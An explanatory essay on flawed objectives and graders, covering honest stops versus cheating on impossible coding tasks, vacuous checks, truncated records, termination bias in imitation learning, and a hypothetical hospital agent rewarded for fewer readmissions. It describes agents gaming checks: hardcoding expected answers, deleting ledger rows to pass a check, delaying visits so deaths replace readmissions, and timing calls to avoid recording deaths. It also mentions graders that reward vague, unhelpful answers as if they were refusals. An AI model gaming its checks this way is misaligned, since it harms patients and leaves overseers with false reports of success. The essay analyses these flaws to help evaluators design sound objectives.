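Partial help is often better than refusal. Suppose 1,000 people ask which common medicines are dangerous together, and 10 of them intend harm. Refusing everyone keeps dangerous information from the 10 but leaves the other 990 without help. An answer that names the combinations to avoid, describes the warning signs and gives the number for poison control, but leaves out doses, helps most of the 990 and gives the 10 little they could use. A grader that records only "complied" or "refused" has no category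 for this answer. A more useful grader would record separately whether the answer contained dangerous detail and whether an ordinary user could act on it. Without the second judgment, a model could pass the test with vague advice that helps users no more than a refusal would.

The opposite mistake is to punish an agent for stopping when it should. Suppose a coding task is impossible because its tests contradict its instructions. Most graders give 0 points to an agent that reports the contradiction and stops, and 1 point to an agent that passes by cheating. Even if the grader gives −1 for cheating it detects, cheating has the higher expected score unless the grader detects at least half of it.

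Giving 0.2 points for an honest stop lowers the necessary detection rate to 40%, but it also makes stopping attractive on tasks the agent could have done. If a wrong solution loses a point, the agent should attempt a task only when its chance of success is above 60%. An evaluator can avoid this trade-off by giving credit only for stops that a reviewer finds justified. The reviewer has to look at the task, but including some tasks known to be impossible makes the judgment much easier.

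Customer-service companies treat justified stopping in different ways. Atlassian doesn't count conversations in which the agent admits that it can't help, so refusals don't inflate the rate, but an honest admission gets no credit. Intercom charges for a handoff if a client company has set up a procedure meant to end in one, so a planned handoff can count as a success, but one that the customer has to ask for does not.

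### Reporting every ending

Most of these problems become visible if a report includes every case the agent started, gives a separate count for each kind of ending, and treats a case as a success only when there is positive evidence that it succeeded. The table does this for an imaginary test of 1,000 coding tasks.

| How the task ended | Evidence for this ending | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | The program returned the right answers to tests that the agent couldn't change | 520 |
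| Not solved | The program returned wrong answers | 230 |
| Ended before the tests finished | The program returned no answers | 90 |
| Cut off | The run reached its limit on time, steps or length | 80 |
| Agent declined or stopped | The agent gave a reason, which a reviewer checked | 60 |
| Testing equipment failed | The log shows an outside error | 20 |

The agent's success rate is 52%. On the same tasks, a grader that accepted all the early exits would have reported 61%. If the evaluator had also dropped the bottom three rows, the rate would have been 610 of 840, or 73%.

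Equipment failures are the only ending the agent probably had no part in, so the evaluator can rerun those 20 tasks. Until then, the rate is between 52% and 54%. If the reviewer finds that 45 of the 60 tasks the agent declined were impossible, the report can list 45 justified stops without adding them to the 520. It can also give the rate for possible tasks (520 of 955, or 54%), as long as the agent doesn't decide which tasks count as impossible.

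The same format works for customers, with one row each for confirmed, silent and escalated chats, and a follow-up sample of the silent ones. Intercom already offers a report with separate rates for confirmed resolutions, assumed resolutions, escalations and pending conversations. Escalated chats also need a follow-up, because the person a customer is handed to may not answer. For the job-training centers, the equivalent would have been to count everyone who enrolled and record whether they had a job on a date the center couldn't choose.

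Requiring positive evidence makes cheating harder but not impossible. Some of the programs that passed Hu and colleagues' strict grader had not solved the problem. The models had written the expected answers into the code, so the programs ran to the end and returned those answers.

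## Testing an objective before and after it is used

A designer can find many of these flaws before anyone trains an agent or fines a hospital. The test needs only the scoring rule, a few example cases and a list of the ways a case can end:

1. List every event that ends a case or stops anyone from recording it, and note who can make it more likely. The end of the observation window belongs on the list.
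2. Take a case that was heading for a bad result, make the event happen first, and read the score.
3. Make the event slightly more common, keep everything else the same, and see which way the total moves.
4. If the score improved in either test, repair the objective and start again from the list.

Medicare's readmission rate fails at step 2. If a patient who returned on day 12 had instead died on day 5, the hospital would have one fewer readmission. If all 1,000 patients died on the way home, the rate would be 0%, the best possible score. In that case, a measure that excludes patients who die would have to divide zero by zero, so it is worth checking whether the software reports an error or a zero.

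For step 3, suppose the objective adds up bad points and gives *w* points to each terminal event. One more terminal event changes the total by:

*w − q*

*q* is the number of points the case would have added if the event had not happened. Medicare's measure gives deaths no points, and half of hospital B's extra deaths prevented a readmission, so each death changed the total by −0.5 on average. Nobody can observe *q*, so the tester should assume that the event happens to the cases that were about to do worst. *q* is then 1 for a yes-or-no readmission, and it was about 10 for the home-visit agent that lost a point for every emergency call.

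Steps 2 and 3 detect different mistakes. A fine for deaths above the expected number passes step 2 if the test supposes that every patient dies, because the fine would be enormous. But at a hospital with 80 deaths and 100 expected, the 81st death adds no fine and may prevent a readmission, so the objective fails step 3.

### Requirements that a stopped system meets

Engineers who verify chips and software have precise terms for this problem. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever, like an absorbing state.

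A *safety* property requires that nothing bad ever happens. When a run violates it, there is a definite moment after which no continuation can undo the violation. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, so at any point in a run, some continuation would still satisfy it. An elevator that never moves meets the safety property "the doors never open between floors" but fails the liveness property "the elevator eventually answers every call".

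Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. "No readmission" has only the safety part, which is why a death satisfies it. Adding "a nurse finds the patient alive at home on day 30" works better than adding "the patient eventually recovers". The latter is useless as a score because no finite record can show that it failed. The day-30 deadline technically makes the nurse's check a safety property too, since a missed deadline can't be met later, but the check still requires something to happen, and a death prevents it.

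A requirement can also hold for an empty reason, which verification researchers call *vacuity*. "Whenever a patient calls for help, the agent eventually books a visit" is true of an agent whose phone line is dead. Beer and colleagues (2001) and Kupferman and Vardi developed automatic checks for this. The checker replaces one part of the requirement with something harder to satisfy and tests again. With G for "at every moment" and F for "now or later", the requirement is:

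G(call → F visit)

Replacing "visit" with "false" gives G(call → F false), which holds only if nobody ever calls. If the system also passes this version, the visits were not the reason it passed the original.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, searched their own automatic checks on AI agents' work for vacuous ones and found 47 that could pass when the work was missing. All 47 were in code that had passed review. In one task, an agent had to repair a set of accounts, and the check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction. The instructions prohibited deleting rows, but the check didn't detect deletions.

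The remedy is to require that the items being checked exist before checking anything else about them. The repaired check confirms that all the original transactions are still present, so it also catches an agent that deletes only a few. For other tasks, the designer has to decide the minimum amount that should exist, and setting it too high rejects legitimate work.

### What an unfinished record proves

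A record can also end before it shows whether a requirement holds. *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, 2003) defines three ways to read such a record. When there is doubt, the requirement counts as true under the *weak* view and false under the *strong* view. The *neutral* view requires as much evidence as a finite record could reasonably supply.

Consider the requirement "the patient stays out of the hospital until a nurse confirms recovery", or in symbols:

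[out U confirmed]

The U stands for "until". The requirement combines a safety property (no hospital stay before the confirmation) with a liveness property (the confirmation eventually comes).

| What the record shows | Weak | Neutral | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the hospital for two days, recovery confirmed on day 3 | True | True | True |
| Readmitted on day 2, before any confirmation | False | False | False |
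| Out of the hospital for three days, then the record breaks off | True | False | False |
| Out of the hospital for three days, then the patient dies | False | False | False |

The bottom row is a complete record, because death rules out any later recovery or readmission. No nurse will ever confirm recovery, so the requirement is false in every view. "Never readmitted" would be true in every view after the same death. If the record simply stopped on day 3, "never readmitted" would still be true in the weak and neutral views. The neutral view is the traditional reading of finite records, and a hospital that uses it gets credit for patients it has lost track of.

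For a group of cases, the strong and weak views give the lowest and highest possible success rates. In the earlier test with 40 successes, 30 failures and 30 cut-off runs, the success rate is 40% in the strong view and 70% in the weak one. A deadline limits how long the outcome can stay uncertain. Under the definitions in *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018), a record that stops on day 4 without a visit weakly satisfies "a visit in less than five days", since the visit could still have come, but a record that reaches day 6 without one does not.

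The weak view is sometimes the right one. Eisner and colleagues point out that it suits a monitor that watches for errors during a test of arbitrary length, where an unmet obligation may only mean that the test was too short. They also show that it matches a hardware reset, which cancels whatever the chip still had to do. That is reasonable if someone else controls the reset, but a chip that could reset itself whenever a difficult request was due would pass without ever answering one.

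### The three-state tests

*DERAIL* includes a three-state task for checking whether a learning algorithm has a built-in bias toward long or short runs. The agent can keep moving between two states or enter a third that ends the run. Continuing for all ten steps is best when every reward is +1, and ending the run early is best when every reward is −1.

*DERAIL* trained each algorithm 15 times with different random starting points. The table shows three public implementations of the imitation method GAIL and one program that learns rewards from comparisons of clips.

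| Algorithm | All rewards +1 | All rewards −1 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, two of the implementations | As good as the expert | Worse than random |
| GAIL, the third implementation | Worse than random | As good as the expert |
| Learning from comparisons | From random to expert, depending on the run | From random to expert, depending on the run |

All three GAIL programs learned from demonstrations by an optimal expert, so the demonstrations don't explain the difference. Two were biased toward positive rewards and the third toward negative ones. Someone who ran only the +1 version would have concluded that two programs worked and one was broken.

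The comparison program used clips of equal length, which, as described earlier, don't show whether ending a run is worthwhile. Because every step was worth the same, the program learned nothing and kept the reward it happened to start with.

The documentation of imitation, a software library for these methods, warns that the same thing happens in popular benchmarks. In CartPole, where a run ends when a pole falls over, an algorithm can succeed by learning only whether rewards are positive or negative. By default, the library now stops with an error if someone tries to train GAIL or either of two related methods on runs of varying length. The documentation recommends fixed-length runs, in which a fallen robot stays on the floor until time is up. A learned value for the end state, such as the one Kostrikov and colleagues introduced, removes the bias, but the rule for ending a run still gives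 every algorithm information about the task.

Fixed-length runs make tests of algorithms fairer, but they don't correct a flawed objective. A 30-day readmission measure has a fixed length, but a patient who dies within the 30 days can still count as meeting the target because they were not readmitted.

For larger systems, a designer can set the rewards to zero and check whether the agent still learns to seek or avoid a terminal event. The emergency-stop experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* is similar.

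### An agent that schedules follow-up care

AI agents already book medical appointments. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reports that Amazon's health agents can handle patients' routine calls on their own, including outside business hours. Suppose a hospital goes further and has an agent schedule calls, home visits and clinic appointments for 1,000 discharged patients a month. The agent loses 1 point for each patient readmitted within 30 days.

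| Terminal event | How the agent can influence it | Score when the event comes first |
|---|---|---|
| The patient dies at home | By booking a visit too late | Improves |
| The patient goes to a hospital whose records the agent's hospital can't see | By directing the patient there | Improves |
| The 30 days run out | By delaying a visit that would lead to admission | Improves |
| The patient stops answering calls | By calling too often or at bad times | No change, because the hospital still records a readmission |

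Three of the four events fail step 2. To see what the agent might learn, suppose 100 patients report shortness of breath. With a visit the same day, 40 are readmitted and 1 dies at home. With a visit the following week, 25 are readmitted and 5 die at home. The agent loses 40 points for the same-day visits and 25 for the later ones, so it learns to book the later visit.

A penalty of just over 1 point per death would pass step 3, but the agent would still choose the delay. Waiting also avoids readmissions among patients who survive, so it prevents 15 readmissions but causes 4 deaths. The penalty must exceed 15 ÷ 4, or 3.75 points, for the same-day visit to score better. The designer should therefore also test the objective on realistic choices, where several things change at once.

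The same problem arises when choosing which patients to call after discharge. *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization* (2026) suggests that AI could identify the patients most likely to benefit from a follow-up call. If "benefit" means fewer hospital visits, then when a caller finds that a patient is dangerously ill and sends them to the hospital, the visit counts against making the call.

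Suppose the hospital sets the penalty at 50 points per death. The same-day visits now receive 90 penalty points and the later ones 275. At that penalty, one readmission is worthwhile if it lowers a patient's risk of dying by more than 2 percentage points. Doctors and patients may disagree with that tradeoff, but at least they can see it. The hospital also starts using insurance claims to count readmissions at all hospitals.

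The hospital doesn't automatically learn of deaths at home, so it has the agent call every patient on day 30 and record who has died. The designer goes through the list again and finds that this creates a new flaw. If a patient has died and nobody answers, the agent avoids losing 50 points. An unanswered call was harmless under the original objective, but now the agent gains by calling once, at a time when the family is out.

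Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check *self-attested* when the party under scrutiny controls the answer. Requiring the answer to exist doesn't fix such a check. It has to use information that party can't control, here death records and calls by hospital staff. The second repair is:

*score = −(readmissions to any hospital within 30 days) − 50 × (deaths within 90 days) − 50 × (patients whose survival to day 90 nobody has confirmed)*

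The last term applies the strong view to missing patients. It would also give the agent a reason to avoid people without a phone or a fixed address, so the hospital has to decide who enters the program.

Several problems remain. A patient who is alive but bedridden scores the same as one who has recovered. The agent can still save a point by delaying a readmission to day 31. If a patient chooses hospice after discharge and dies as expected, the agent loses 50 points, so a person should handle those referrals. The agent could also fill the clinic's same-day appointments with its own patients. People outside the program would then wait longer, and their deaths would not affect its score.

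### Monitoring after launch

Once the agent is in use, the hospital should plot deaths next to readmissions. It should decide which combinations will trigger a review before it sees the figures, because managers who set the rule afterwards can find reasons to discount extra deaths. The most important combination is a fall in readmissions with a rise in deaths, which looks like a success to anyone who checks only the target.

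The rule has to allow for chance. Suppose 80 of each month's 1,000 patients normally die within 30 days. Chance alone would produce more than 97 deaths in about one month in 50, so 97 is a reasonable monthly threshold. But if the agent raised deaths by 10%, to 88 a month, the count would exceed 97 in only about one month in seven. A yearly threshold of 1,019 deaths has the same false-alarm rate and would detect that increase nearly nine times in ten. The hospital needs the monthly threshold to detect a large increase quickly, and the yearly one to detect a small, steady increase.

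Neither threshold works if deaths are missing from the records. HIV programs in Africa have dealt with this by tracing a random sample of the patients who disappeared. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) covers 165,464 patients in Zambia, of whom 28,111 were more than 90 days late for an appointment. Health workers searched for 2,892 of these late patients by phone, by bicycle and on foot, making at least three attempts to find each one.

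Researchers learned what had happened to 75% of a sample of patients whom clinics had lost track of, and 17% of the lost patients had died. Adding this information raised the estimated two-year death rate for all patients from 1.9% to 7.0%. At one clinic, the corrected rate was 23 times the original. A ranking based on the original records would have favored clinics that lost track of their dying patients.

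The quarter they couldn't trace makes the death rate among lost patients uncertain. By a rough calculation, it could be anywhere from 13%, if all the untraced patients were alive, to 38%, if all of them were dead. Each program needs its own sample because the rate can differ widely between programs. In *Overestimates of Survival after HAART* (2008), on another African treatment program, nearly 60% of the patients first classed as lost had died. *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* (2008), on clinics in western Kenya, also used tracing to learn which patients were most likely to disappear, so that staff could look for them sooner.

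A comparison group shows whether the agent caused a change. Medicare's penalty left no such group because it applied to nearly every large hospital at once, but a hospital that introduces an agent can randomly assign some patients to its existing schedulers. However, each group needs about 19,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 8.0% to 8.8%. A hospital that split 1,000 patients a month evenly between the groups would need more than three years, and if the agent did raise deaths by that much, about 150 patients would have died as a result by then. Several hospitals should therefore pool their results. Meanwhile, doctors can review individual deaths, starting with patients who had reported symptoms to the agent.

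### What these checks can miss

The tests cover only the events on the list. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a check for invented legal citations that searched each document for citations to case-law series on a reference list, then verified the ones it found. An invented case in an unlisted series passed because the search never found it. Invented cases are especially likely to name an unlisted series, so the check was more likely to miss an invented citation than a real one.

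Once an objective has been repaired until it passes a test, passing that test is weaker evidence that the objective works. After Bhardwaj and colleagues fixed their checks, they tried them on 209 pieces of deliberately ruined work, and the checks accepted none. When they ruined the work in new ways without changing the checks, the checks accepted 23.3%. A second list of test cases, written by someone who knows the purpose of the objective but hasn't seen the scoring rule, is a better test than rerunning the first list.

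Counting every case from start to finish can reveal an exit that nobody listed, because the listed endings won't add up to the number of cases that started. It won't reveal people who never entered the count, such as a patient the agent's hospital declined to admit. The researchers watched the StarCraft agents play and found an exit that nobody would have thought to list: leaving the area where the training program controls them.

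Harm can also appear after observation ends. In the heart failure registry, most of the rise in one-year mortality came after day 30, when neither the readmission measure nor a 30-day monitor would detect it. A 90-day window would include deaths on day 40 but would miss a decline that takes a year. The hospital could follow a random sample from both the agent's group and the comparison group for a year, but by then it may have replaced the agent with a newer version.
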